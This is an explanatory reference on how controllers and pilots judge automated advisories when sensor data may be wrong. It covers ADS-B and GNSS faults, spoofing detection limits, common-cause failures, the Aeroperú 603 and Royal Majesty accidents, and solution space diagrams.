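# How operators judge automated advice when sensor data may be faulty

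## How a sensor fault becomes bad advice

Automated decision support is software that takes measurements of a physical system and recommends an action to the operator in charge. It may advise an air traffic controller to give an aircraft a new heading, a pilot to climb, or a power station operator to adjust a pump or valve. Such a recommendation is called an advisory. The operator can usually accept or reject it, and often has only seconds to choose.

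The software's only information about the world is its data, so a program without bugs can still recommend something dangerous if the data are wrong. Testers can hope to catch programming errors before the system enters service by feeding in inputs whose correct answers they know. Testing the code will not reveal errors in the data the system later receives, so someone has to compare those data with the world while the system is running. The usual cause of wrong data is a sensor fault, a term that covers any error in measured or transmitted data, whether it began in the instrument or on the way from it.

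Advice is valid when it is right for the true state of the world, not just for the data the system received. Efficiency is a separate property that concerns saving time or fuel. A forty-mile detour around empty sky is valid but wasteful. A shortcut may save time and fuel, but it is invalid if it leads to a collision with another aircraft.

Some new AI tools in air traffic management give advice on efficiency. SMART, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to deploy in autumn 2026, suggests reroutes around weather and congestion. FAA facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, according to figures from Delta Air Lines in AJC's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). That number measures how useful the suggestions looked to the people who received them, but not what would happen if one of the tool's 200 or so data streams became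 faulty. The head of the company that builds SMART said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that controllers remain in charge of keeping aircraft apart. A bad reroute is therefore more likely to waste fuel than to bring two aircraft together.

### From measurement to screen

Advice about separation leaves less room for sensor error. Suppose a controller must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Aircraft A and B are flying at the same height and at 480 knots, which is 8 nautical miles a minute. B is heading east. The system advises the controller to turn A due north, straight towards the point where it leaves the sector. Whether this turn is safe depends on where B is.

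Radar can measure B's position from the ground. The FAA's *Section 5. Surveillance Systems* (2015), a chapter of the agency's manual for pilots, explains that the time a radio pulse takes to go out and come back gives the range, and the position of the rotating antenna gives the direction. For altitude, however, FAA facilities display what the aircraft itself reports, according to another edition of *Section 5. Surveillance Systems*. A radar screen therefore depends on the aircraft's own instruments for altitude but not for horizontal position.

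The other route begins on board B. A receiver computes the aircraft's position from the signals of global navigation satellite systems (GNSS, of which GPS is one), and a transmitter broadcasts it about once a second. This is called automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast (ADS-B). The US rule, eCFR's *§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, defines it as a periodic broadcast of the aircraft's three-dimensional position and velocity. ADS-B takes no measurements of its own, so it also broadcasts any errors made by B's navigation equipment.

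The broadcast also includes codes that rate the quality of the position. One of them, the Navigation Integrity Category, runs from 0 to 11. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), 11 means the aircraft is within 7.5 metres of the stated position, and 0 means the uncertainty is more than 20 nautical miles. These codes are useful when reception is poor, but less useful when a receiver has locked on to a counterfeit signal, because the code comes from the same aircraft as the position.

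The US rule, in the copy on CustomsMobile, allows up to 2.0 seconds between measuring a position and transmitting it, and at most 0.6 seconds of that delay may go uncorrected. B travels about 150 metres in 0.6 seconds, which is trivial compared with a 5-mile limit. Real errors can be far larger, and field comparisons with radar have found gaps of up to 7.5 nautical miles.

A control centre may then merge its sources through fusion, which the FAA's *Glossary F* defines as combining all available surveillance sources into a single tracked target on the display. The FAA's *N JO 7210.872* lists benefits that include better accuracy, redundancy and an end to significant jumps in a target's position. But smoothing probably also makes faults harder to notice. A symbol that leaps four miles sideways is one of the plainest signs of a bad source, and a controller who looks at a smoothed track may never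 see the leap. Controllers do get some warnings, such as the letters TRK beside a target, which under the FAA's *N JO 7110.588* (2012) mean that they can no longer use that track for radar separation. The notice also supplies a set phrase for telling a pilot that the aircraft's ADS-B transmitter seems to have failed.

Next comes the calculation. The most common measure of conflict in aviation is the closest point of approach, according to Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution Space Path Planning*. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be B's position relative to A, and $\mathbf{v}$ its velocity relative to A. If both aircraft hold their courses, the time and distance of closest approach are

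$$t^{*}=-\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v}},\qquad d=\left|\mathbf{r}+t^{*}\mathbf{v}\right|.$$

Suppose that B is really 40 miles west and 40 miles north of A. If A flies north and B flies east (ignoring the time A needs to turn), the formula gives a distance of zero after 5 minutes, so they collide. Now suppose that the system's position for B is one minute old, which puts B 8 miles further back, at 48 miles west. The formula then gives 5.7 miles after 5.5 minutes. That distance satisfies the limit, so the system recommends the turn.

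A better algorithm would not help. In tests on a Dutch sector, Zou and colleagues' path planner found a conflict-free path in 3.69 milliseconds on average, but given the wrong position for B, it could produce a dangerous path just as quickly. The controller may see only A's call sign and a heading of 360 degrees, with no indication of how old B's position is.

### Kinds of sensor fault

A minute's delay is only one way to put B in the wrong place. The table takes the same advisory and varies the fault.

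| Fault | What happens to the data | What it does to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | Every position is wrong by the same amount | An offset of 8 miles back along B's track hides the collision for as long as the offset lasts |
| Delay | Correct values arrive late | B appears behind its true place by 0.13 miles for each second of delay; if B turns, the calculation still uses the old course |
| Drift | The error grows slowly | Early advice is valid and later advice is not, with no clear moment of change |
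| Frozen value | The last value repeats | The error in B's position grows by 8 miles a minute |
| Dropout | No value arrives | The system may extrapolate, withhold its advice or leave B out, in which case every heading looks clear of B |
| False signal | Plausible but invented values arrive | B may appear anywhere, or an aircraft that does not exist may prompt a needless turn |

The direction of an error matters as much as its size. If B were actually 48 miles west and the data put it at 40, the system would predict a collision that wasn't going to happen and send A on a detour, which is inefficient but safe as long as the detour is clear. Which measurement is wrong also matters. A frozen position becomes obvious fairly soon because aircraft do not stop in mid-air, but a frozen altitude looks normal until the aircraft climbs or descends.

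Deliberate interference has made dropouts and false signals routine in parts of the world. Jamming blocks satellite navigation signals so that receivers cannot lock on, while spoofing imitates the signals so that receivers compute a false position or time. EASA looks for jamming in ADS-B data by counting how many aircraft in an area have a bad integrity category (7 is the boundary between good and bad) after a long enough period of good signal earlier in the flight. It looks for spoofing by checking for successive positions that would require a physically impossible speed. Its list of mainly affected airspace for the week to 25 November 2026 contained 43 flight information regions, including Ankara, Warsaw, Delhi and Cairo.

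### Advice, display or both

An advisory tool and a radar screen need not draw on the same data. Radar does not supply an aircraft's planned route or its range of possible speeds, and a tool that needs those may take them from ADS-B, position included, while the screen goes on showing radar positions. A fault can then reach the advice and leave the display alone, or the reverse. It can also reach both. In the example, everything turns on whether B is 40 miles west of A (collision) or 48 (a safe pass at 5.7 miles):

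| Where the fault is | B's true distance west | Distance used for the advice | Distance on the display | What the controller can see | Right response to "turn north" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 48 | 48 | 48 | Agreement | Accept |
| Advice only | 40 | 48 | 40 | Mismatch | Reject |
| Display only | 48 | 48 | 40 | Mismatch | Accept |
| Both | 40 | 48 | 48 | Agreement | Reject |

When the fault is only in the advice, the symbols on the screen are in their true places. A controller who projects the two tracks forward will see them meet, although the system recommends the turn as safe. When the fault is only in the display, the controller sees the same thing, but the advice is valid. The controller can tell from the mismatch that something is wrong, but not what. Noticing a fault is called detection, and working out which source is wrong and how is called diagnosis. A controller who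 detects the fault but guesses the source has an even chance of choosing the collision.

A fault that affects both the advisory tool and the display leaves no mismatch between them. The screen looks the same as a healthy system's, so the operator cannot find the fault by studying it more carefully. Engineers call this a common-cause fault, meaning a single fault that corrupts two or more sources so that they agree but are wrong. Fusion can produce one if the tool and the display both take their positions from the same merged track. The FAA counts redundancy among fusion's benefits, but it protects against such a fault only where a second, independent sensor covers the same aircraft. In some places ADS-B is used to fill gaps in radar coverage, so radar cannot serve as that second sensor. An error in aircraft B's altimeter will also affect both the display and the tool if both rely on the altitude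 B reports.

Even the mismatches that a controller could see are hard to spot in practice. If the advisory gives only a heading, the controller has to work out the assumptions about aircraft B behind it by projecting the traffic mentally, with ten other aircraft on the screen. Some displays make the comparison easier by drawing the limits on which the advice is based. The solution space diagram, for example, shows the headings and speeds that would keep a chosen aircraft clear of others.

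### Who acts, and how far to trust

The harm that a bad advisory can do depends partly on what happens if the operator does nothing. Past, current and planned systems at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht control centre, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, differ in how much they leave to the controller. The older software identified possible conflicts and left the controller to find a solution, TU Delft (2024) reported. In March 2024 the centre introduced LORD, a tool related to the solution space diagram, which shows controllers the safe and unsafe actions and lets them choose. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes plans for the next system to propose the best solutions and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry them out by itself.

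In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) set out four levels of AI. At level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At level 1, it assists a person who decides. At level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and at level 3, it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

Management by exception would fall at level 2, because the system carries out its advice unless the operator vetoes it in time. If a system only gives advice and a busy controller ignores its suggestion to turn aircraft A north, A does not turn. Under management by exception with a limit of, say, 30 seconds, A would turn into aircraft B's path without anyone agreeing to the turn. EASA warns in the same paper that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and lists training, alerting, override and recovery among the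 requirements for a workable human role.

Operators can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance is following advice that one should reject, which includes letting a veto period run out. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own weighing of the evidence. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that one should follow. Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation* gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it stray off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Paper-mill operators undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them. In air traffic control, Zou and colleagues attribute the small number of decision aids in real operations to limited acceptance by controllers.

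Lee and See define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose if the agent fails. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. A controller who distrusts an advisory may still accept it for lack of time to work out anything better. Safety depends on calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. People tend to over-rely on automation when they trust it more than its capabilities justify, and to under-rely on it when they trust it less.

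In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to the wide use of calibration. Calibration presupposes that somebody can tell a correct output from an incorrect one and that the problem is fixed and well defined, and they argue that many decisions made with AI meet neither condition. The objection has some force for reroutes, where people may disagree about what a good route is. It is much weaker for separation, because whether A and B come within 5 miles of each other is a matter of fact, even if the controller learns it only afterwards.

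For sensor faults, the concepts of resolution and specificity that Lee and See add to calibration may be more useful than calibration itself. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Functional specificity is whether trust attaches to particular parts of a system or to the whole, and temporal specificity is whether it follows changes from moment to moment. An advisory tool might be right 99 times in 100 over a year, but wrong half the time during the hour in which one aircraft is broadcasting a false position. A controller whose trust matches the yearly figure is well calibrated on average but trusts the tool far too much during that hour. It would be better to doubt only the advice that depends on that aircraft's position, for as long as the fault lasts, and to go on using the rest. To do that, the controller has to know which data each piece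 of advice depends on, and a good track record doesn't provide that information.

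## Finding a source that can check the advice

An operator who wants to check an advisory has to know which sensors it came from and find a source of the same information that doesn't use them. The advice to turn aircraft A north depends on aircraft B's position, which the tool took from B's ADS-B broadcast, and so from B's satellite receiver. Radar would be a good check. Asking B's pilot for the position may be a poor check, since the pilot will probably read it off a display that uses the same receiver. The controller would do better to ask how far B is from a ground radio beacon.

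The list of sensors has to go back to the point of measurement, such as an antenna or a pressure port, because two screens from different makers may share one sensor. It also has to cover each quantity separately, since radar can check B's position but not an altitude that B itself reports. Nobody can trace all this in the seconds before a turn, so operators have to learn it in advance unless the display shows it.

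### One receiver, many instruments

Satellite navigation needs the most care because so many instruments use it. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a Boeing presentation, traces the receiver's output through an airliner. The table lists the main systems that depend on that output.

| System | What it takes from GNSS | What a lost or false signal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving map and flight management computer | Position | Put the aircraft in the wrong place on the map |
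| Autopilot and head-up display | Position | Give misleading guidance, or remove the ability to fly some approaches |
| Terrain warning system | Position | Set off false warnings, suppress real ones or shift the terrain map |
| ADS-B transponder | Position and velocity | Stop the broadcast, or send controllers a false position |
| Ground speed readout | Velocity | Show a speed that doesn't fit the airspeed |
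| Aircraft clock | Time and date | Pass a wrong time to other systems |
| Datalink (text messages between pilots and controllers) | Time | Make messages invalid or lose them |

IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists further systems that could be lost, including satellite communications, the collision avoidance system and the tools that warn of a runway overrun (*GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment*, 2026). Clausnitzer's FAA presentation *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* (2024) adds the electronic flight bag, the device on which pilots keep their charts.

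Suppose a false signal moves aircraft B's computed position 8 miles back along its track. The cockpit map, the terrain display and the screen of a controller who relies only on ADS-B will all show the same 8-mile error. A pilot who compares the map with the terrain display and then asks that controller for a position is using the same faulty measurement each time.

Some of these systems compare satellite data with other sensors. But according to Murphy, engineers designed those checks for signal failures, and nobody has quantified how well they work against spoofing. Other systems do little or no checking, and many functions use the receiver's time without checking it. IATA says spoofing sometimes produces a false position without any cockpit warning.

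It advises crews to cross-check their position against ground radio beacons, the inertial navigation system, the view outside and air traffic control. Some of these are better checks than others. Ground beacons don't depend on satellites. An inertial system calculates position from the aircraft's own accelerations, so it needs no outside signal, but its error grows with time. Hybrid designs use satellite data to correct that error, so a false signal may contaminate the backup as well. Boeing's list of work in progress includes making hybrid systems more resilient. Air traffic control can check position independently only where the controller has radar or something similar.

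Murphy reports Boeing data on 305,510 flights made between June 2024 and May 2025 by 886 aircraft with monitoring software, nearly all of them 777s. About 30% of the flights recorded some symptom of interference. Most of those flights lost the signal, which crews tend to notice, but 19% of them had position errors, or about one in 18 of all flights. The position recovered before landing in 88% of the cases with position errors but not in the rest, so a crew could leave the affected area and still have a bad receiver.

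### What agreement is worth

An operator should be more confident in the advice when a second source agrees with it, but how much more depends on whether the two sources can fail together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the source behind the advice is faulty 1% of the time. A second source agrees with it 98% of the time when there is no fault, and 2% of the time by chance when there is one.

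In 100,000 checks, the first source is sound 99,000 times, and the second agrees with it in 97,020 of those. The first source is faulty the other 1,000 times, and the second agrees with it in only 20 of those. So when the two sources agree, the probability of a fault is 20 in 97,040, or about 0.02%, which is lower by a factor of nearly 50 than with the first source alone.

If half of all faults are common-cause, the sources agree on all 500 of those and, by chance, on 10 of the other 500. The probability of a fault when the sources agree is then 510 in 97,530, or about 0.5%. The operator sees the same agreement as before, but a fault is 25 times as likely.

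In general, let $p$ be the probability of a fault, $a$ the chance of agreement without a fault, $q$ the chance of accidental agreement with one, and $c$ the share of faults that are common-cause. Then

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{agreement})=\frac{p\,[c+(1-c)q]}{p\,[c+(1-c)q]+(1-p)\,a}.$$

| Share of faults that are common-cause | Probability of a fault if the sources agree | Probability of a fault if they disagree |
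|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.52% | 20% |
| 100% | 1.02% | 0% |

If even 10% of faults are common-cause, agreement is about six times less reassuring. A more precise second instrument hardly helps. Even if it never agreed by accident, the 0.52% in the third row would fall only to 0.51%. A crude but independent source helps much more. If it agrees 90% of the time when the first instrument is sound, and 10% of the time by chance when there is a fault, the risk falls to 0.11%. However, it also causes more false alarms, since it disagrees with a sound instrument one time in ten.

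Even with fully independent sources, two in three mismatches occur when the first source is correct and the second is wrong (right-hand column).

These results also assume that the first source is faulty 1% of the time, which would be far too low in airspace with heavy interference. If it were faulty 20% of the time, the risk that it was wrong despite agreement would be 0.5% with independent sources and 11.5% if half the faults were common-cause. Spoofing is likely to raise the number of faults and the share that are common-cause, so an operator should discount agreement between satellite-based instruments most heavily where interference is known.

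### Aeroperú flight 603

On 2 October 1996 a Boeing 757 took off from Lima at night, bound for Santiago. Someone had left tape over its static ports, the small openings used to measure the pressure of the surrounding air. Lopez reported in *Flight International* that searchers found three of the ports still covered. The altimeters, airspeed indicators and air-data computers were in working order, but they all depended on the static ports, so this one careless maintenance error made all their readings unreliable.

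According to Ladkin (1996), a digest of press reports, the co-pilot declared an emergency about five minutes after take-off and told the controllers that the crew had no airspeed or altitude indications. The crew then asked the ground for this information, which looks sensible, and the controller read out the aircraft's position and altitude from the radar screen. In one exchange in Code7700's *Case Study Aeroperu 603*, the co-pilot asked whether they were at 4,000 feet, and the controller confirmed it.

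The radar had measured the 757's position, but the altitude came from the plane's transponder, which took it from the aircraft's own altitude system and so from the taped ports. The controller was therefore reading the pilots' own bad data back to them. It probably made things worse that the same controller read the reliable position and the unreliable altitude off the same screen, without distinguishing between them.

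The aircraft carried an independent source of height data, a radio altimeter. It bounces radio waves off the surface below and does not rely on air pressure. It also feeds the ground proximity warnings, which sounded in the cockpit. The captain took those warnings to be false because the controller's altitude matched the pressure altimeter, according to *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the official investigation. The aircraft hit the sea 29 minutes after take-off, killing all 70 people on board. According to Ladkin, the captain's altimeter was then showing about 9,500 feet.

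BAAA's *Crash of a Boeing 757-23A off Lima* reproduces the findings of Peru's Accident Investigation Board, which criticised the captain for not following the procedure for ground proximity alarms and not noticing the radio altimeters, and the co-pilot for not being more insistent. The Board also found that three successive inspections had missed the tape. Its criticism of the captain is fair on procedure, but it gives little weight to how convincing the false check must have been. Other alarms were contradicting each other, with one warning that the aircraft was flying too slowly and another that it was flying too fast, so two matching altitudes would have looked like the most reliable information available.

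### The *Royal Majesty*

The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had several independent sources and used them badly. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a loose cable on the GPS antenna. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the GPS unit lost its satellite data and switched to dead reckoning, updating the last known position from the ship's compass and speed log. Dead reckoning did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west-southwest. The next evening the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the ship's log, it had been off course for about 33 hours, not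 the 24 that Lee and See gave.

As a cross-check, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS unit had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so the two positions still agreed as the ship drifted, and the alarm never sounded. The officers had heard that alarm during earlier spells of bad GPS reception, so its silence probably reassured them. This case belongs in the bottom row of the table above, where every fault is common-cause and agreement is no evidence that the position is right.

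The crew could have checked the position against another receiver on the same bridge. It used Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land, and showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The autopilot could use either receiver but could not compare them. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. If the error had grown steadily, it would have been around 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

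Checking the buoys might still have saved the ship. The chief officer saw an object on radar when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and he assumed it was the right one. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west, that matched by coincidence. The calculation used a probability of 2% for this kind of accidental agreement.

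His successor on watch never found the second buoy, but told the captain that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had missed the buoy. The captain had asked about the buoys several times that evening, and because of these reports he did not verify the position himself. He had asked for an independent check but unknowingly received the GPS position again, much as the Aeroperú pilots received their own altimeter's reading.

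Lookouts also reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the officer on watch did nothing about either. The depth alarm was at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual 3 metres, it might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the autopilot's maker, called this a "silent" failure and asked for systems that compare independent receivers and alert the crew to discrepancies. This makes sense because software can compare positions continuously, without depending on the crew's attention. But the 200-metre alarm also compared positions automatically, and it failed because its designers had not foreseen that the two inputs could become the same.

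### Integrity figures that a system reports about itself

Satellite receivers and ADS-B transponders rate the quality of their own data. How well that rating can substitute for a second source depends on how the equipment calculates it.

A receiver finds its distance from each satellite by timing the signal. It needs four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns (three for position and one for the error in its clock). When more satellites are available, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses the extra measurements to test whether all the measurements fit a single position.

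The idea is easier to see in one dimension. Suppose aircraft B is on a straight line between two beacons 100 miles apart, 40 miles from the western one and 60 from the eastern. If a fault changes the first distance to 32, the two add up to 92, which is impossible, and the monitor raises an alarm. But if someone imitates both beacons and supplies distances of 32 and 68, the total is 100 and the monitor raises no alarm, although B appears 8 miles west of its true position.

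The same thing happens with real satellites. Let $\mathbf{y}$ be the measured distances, relative to those expected at a rough starting position, $\mathbf{x}$ the four unknowns and $H$ a matrix that describes the satellites' geometry. The receiver finds the best-fitting solution $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and examines the residual, which is whatever the solution fails to explain:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}=(H^{\mathsf T}H)^{-1}H^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{y},\qquad \mathbf{r}=\mathbf{y}-H\hat{\mathbf{x}}.$$

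One bad satellite among many good ones usually leaves a large residual. A spoofer who generates every signal to suit a false position $\mathbf{x}_f$ makes $\mathbf{y}=H\mathbf{x}_f$, so the receiver computes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{x}_f$ and $\mathbf{r}=0$, a perfect fit. Real attacks are often messier. Murphy notes that receivers may pick up a mixture of genuine and counterfeit signals, which gives the monitor an inconsistency to detect. But RAIM tests only whether the signals are consistent, not where they came from. Clausnitzer points out that civil signals are unencrypted and unauthenticated, and that most devices accept them "blindly". Signal authentication, one of the remedies Murphy lists, would let receivers check the signals' origin.

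ADS-B's quality codes have the same weakness. When a position comes from satellites, the receiver's own integrity monitoring determines the radius given by the Navigation Integrity Category. Another code, the Source Integrity Level, gives the probability that the true position lies outside that radius without an alert, but it is based on assumptions about how equipment fails and does not account for an attacker. A spoofed aircraft can therefore broadcast a false position with an excellent rating, which is why EASA uses the codes to look for jamming but not for spoofing.

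Operators should, however, take a bad rating seriously. When the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS unit lost its satellites, it correctly warned of the problem by chirping for one second, displaying the letters SOL and DR on a small screen, and marking its output as invalid. The autopilot's software did not read the marker, and the officers copied down the coordinates hour after hour without noticing the letters beside them.

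### Switching to the backup

An independent source may not be enough, even when operators are warned to consult it. In *Fast and Frugal Operators Sub-Optimally Adapt To Machine Failure*, Youmans and Ohlsson (2006) asked 102 psychology students to run a simulated juice factory. The students added liquid from two holding tanks to a mixing tank, to produce 150 gallons as fast as possible without overheating it. Colours and gauges both showed the temperature of every tank. The students practised with only the colours, then were told that the gauges gave the same information and that they should switch if one set gave them trouble.

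The researchers divided the students at random into three groups of 34. For one group, everything worked. For the other two, the colours began to show the liquid in the holding tanks as cool about halfway through each round, whatever its real temperature, while the gauges stayed correct. One of these two groups also received a warning that the colours and gauges might not match. The warning paused the simulation, drew arrows between the colours and the gauges, and reappeared on every later screen with a malfunction. The table shows how many students in each group completed each round without overheating the tank.

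| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Colours faulty, no warning | 38% | 29% | 53% |
| Colours faulty, with warning | 32% | 38% | 32% |

The warning did not clearly help. In the next round, students who had failed tended to add less juice at a time rather than change instruments, and they did so even before the fault appeared. Youmans and Ohlsson describe this as trying a weaker version of the action that had caused the trouble.

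Their earlier experiments with the same factory suggest that practice was the cause. Among students who had practised with the colours, 6% succeeded in the first round when the colours failed, rising to 36% by the third. When the gauges failed instead, 60% succeeded in the first round and 70% in the third, not far below the rates with no fault. More thorough training, including an exercise in identifying faulty instruments, generally raised scores but did little to make people switch.

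The participants were students who had a short training session and no lives at stake, so the percentages are weak evidence about professional controllers or pilots. Like many real warnings, the one in the study showed that there was a mismatch but not which instrument was wrong. The students could find out from the mixing tank's own temperature display, which still worked. If the tank grew hotter after they added supposedly cool liquid, the colours had to be wrong.

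## Seeing a mismatch between the advice and the display

An independent source helps only if the operator notices that it conflicts with the advice. A controller who receives only a heading has little to compare with the radar symbols. The solution space diagram makes the comparison easier because it shows the limits that the advice is based on.

### Building the diagram

*Ecological Interface Design*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology (Bijsterbosch, 2015), explains how to construct the diagram. In an example with round numbers, aircraft B is 40 miles due north of aircraft A and flying east at 450 knots. Aircraft A is a faster jet at the same height and can fly at 440 to 520 knots. The controller must keep the two at least 5 miles apart.

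Two lines from A that just touch a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B form a wedge. It opens towards B and reaches 7.2 degrees to either side of due north. If A's velocity relative to B (A's velocity minus B's) points into the wedge, and neither aircraft turns or changes speed, A will come within 5 miles of B.

Controllers tell a pilot which heading and speed to fly, not which relative velocity, so the next step adds B's velocity to every point of the wedge. On a diagram where distance from the centre stands for speed, this slides the wedge 450 knots to the east without turning it. The shifted wedge is B's conflict zone, which the controller can compare directly with A's actual heading and speed.

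Two circles around aircraft A's symbol mark its lowest and highest speeds, and the ring between them represents the speeds A can fly. The software adds a conflict zone for every other aircraft nearby. The solution space is the part of the ring that no conflict zone covers.

In symbols, let $\mathbf{r}$ be B's position relative to A, $R$ the separation standard and $\mathbf{v}_B$ B's velocity. The conflict zone contains every velocity for A of the form

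$$\mathbf{v}_A=\mathbf{v}_B+\mathbf{u},\qquad \angle(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{r})<\arcsin\frac{R}{|\mathbf{r}|}.$$

If A flies a heading of 062 degrees at 510 knots, it moves east at 450 knots and north at 240. B also moves east at 450 knots, so relative to B, A flies due north at 4 miles a minute, in the middle of the wedge. The two collide after ten minutes. If A keeps the same heading but slows to 450 knots, it falls behind and passes 9.7 miles from B.

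A trained controller can read B's speed and heading from the tip of a zone. The wedge opens towards B and is wider when B is nearer, and the rate at which it widens shows how fast the two aircraft are closing. In Bijsterbosch's version, the colour shows how soon they would lose separation: grey for more than three minutes, orange for 90 seconds to three minutes, and red for less than 90 seconds. The diagram doesn't include height, so it can't show that a climb would solve the problem.

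### Drawing the zone from a false position

In Bijsterbosch's design, radar positions the aircraft symbols and ADS-B positions the conflict zones. If aircraft B's ADS-B position lags 7.5 miles behind the aircraft, it has an in-trail error, meaning an error along the aircraft's own track. At 450 knots, that distance is one minute of flight.

The radar symbol is still due north of A, but the software builds the zone for an aircraft 40 miles north and 7.5 miles west. B's reported velocity is correct, so the tip of the wedge stays where it was, and the wedge swings around it by

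$$\arctan\frac{7.5}{40}\approx 10.6^\circ.$$

The misplaced wedge has a half-width of about 7.1 degrees, so it covers relative courses from 3.6 to 17.7 degrees west of north. Due north, which leads straight to the real aircraft, lies outside it. The table shows how this affects three possible instructions.

| Instruction to A | True closest distance to B | Closest distance calculated from ADS-B | Appearance on the diagram |
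|---|---|---|---|
| Heading 062 at 510 knots | 0 miles (collision) | 7.5 miles | Clear |
| Heading 062 at 450 knots | 9.7 miles | 2.4 miles | Blocked |
| Heading 360 at 510 knots | 26.5 miles | 20.8 miles | Clear |

The diagram shows a collision course as open and a safe alternative as blocked. Any advisory the tool computes from the same data will agree with the diagram, so a controller who checks the advice only against the diagram will find no mismatch.

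To find the mismatch between the diagram and the radar symbol, the controller has to compare the direction in which the wedge opens with the direction from A's symbol to B's. These should be parallel, but the tip of the wedge is usually some distance from A's symbol, so the controller is comparing lines in different parts of the screen. The 10.6-degree difference is slightly less than the angle a clock's minute hand turns in two minutes.

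This is probably manageable with one other aircraft nearby. In heavier traffic the zones overlap, and the controller first has to work out which zone belongs to which aircraft. In his briefing, Bijsterbosch warned the people testing his design about aircraft in line with each other, because the nearest one's wide zone can cover the furthest one's narrow zone. A lag can also open a false gap. If one aircraft follows another and the rear one's zone slips further back, free space appears between them, and a tool that searches for efficient routes may send a third aircraft through it.

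### Distance

The swing shrinks with distance. The table below uses the collision course from the example, in which A closes on B at 4 miles a minute.

| True distance to B | Time until separation is lost | Swing of the zone | Half-width of the zone as drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 23.8 minutes | 4.3° | 2.9° |
| 50 miles | 11.3 minutes | 8.5° | 5.7° |
| 40 miles | 8.8 minutes | 10.6° | 7.1° |
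| 30 miles | 6.3 minutes | 14.0° | 9.3° |
| 20 miles | 3.8 minutes | 20.6° | 13.5° |
| 15 miles | 2.5 minutes | 26.6° | 17.3° |

Bijsterbosch judged that nobody could realistically see such errors at long range with the naked eye, so he kept his test conflicts within 50 miles. He based this limit on the geometry and a preliminary experiment, not on a measured threshold of human vision, and it would also depend on the size of the diagram and the number of zones on it. But the fault is certainly easier to see at shorter range, which is unfortunate because the controller then has less time to act on it.

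The danger, unlike the swing, does not shrink with distance. In every row of the table, the zone has swung by more than its own half-width, so the collision course looks clear. The reason is simple. A relative course that leads straight to the real B passes the reported B at a distance equal to the sideways part of the error. If $\varepsilon$ is the size of the error and $\psi$ is the angle between its direction and the line of sight from A to B, a collision course looks clear whenever

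$$\varepsilon\,|\sin\psi|>R.$$

This condition doesn't depend on the distance between the aircraft. With an error of 7.5 miles and a separation standard of 5, it holds for any angle between about 42 and 138 degrees. An error whose sideways part is less than 5 miles can't hide a direct collision course, but it can hide a close pass. If the sideways part is 3 miles, a pass at 2.1 miles may look like one at 5.1.

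The swing itself does depend on the true distance $d$:

$$\theta=\arctan\frac{\varepsilon\sin\psi}{d+\varepsilon\cos\psi}.$$

In the opening example of this reference, the system advises A to turn north, and the error is at 45 degrees to the line of sight. B is 57 miles from A, and its position is 8 miles out of date. The zone swings by only 5.2 degrees, and its edge misses the collision course by 0.6 degrees. That gap is enough for the software to accept the turn, but a controller would have almost no chance of seeing it.

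### In-trail and off-track errors

An off-track error shows an aircraft to one side of its real track. The error's effect on the diagram depends on the observer's position. An error across the line of sight swings the zone, while an error along the line of sight changes the zone's width.

B is crossing from west to east in front of A, so an in-trail error lies across the line of sight. If B had an off-track error of 7.5 miles instead, ADS-B would place it 32.5 or 47.5 miles due north of A. The zone's half-width would change from 7.2 degrees to 8.9 or 6.0, but the zone would still point in the right direction and cover the collision course. At worst, the controller would accept a pass at about 4.2 miles, believing it was 5, which breaks the rule but is far from a collision. For an aircraft flying straight at A, the effects are reversed, and an off-track error changes the zone's direction.

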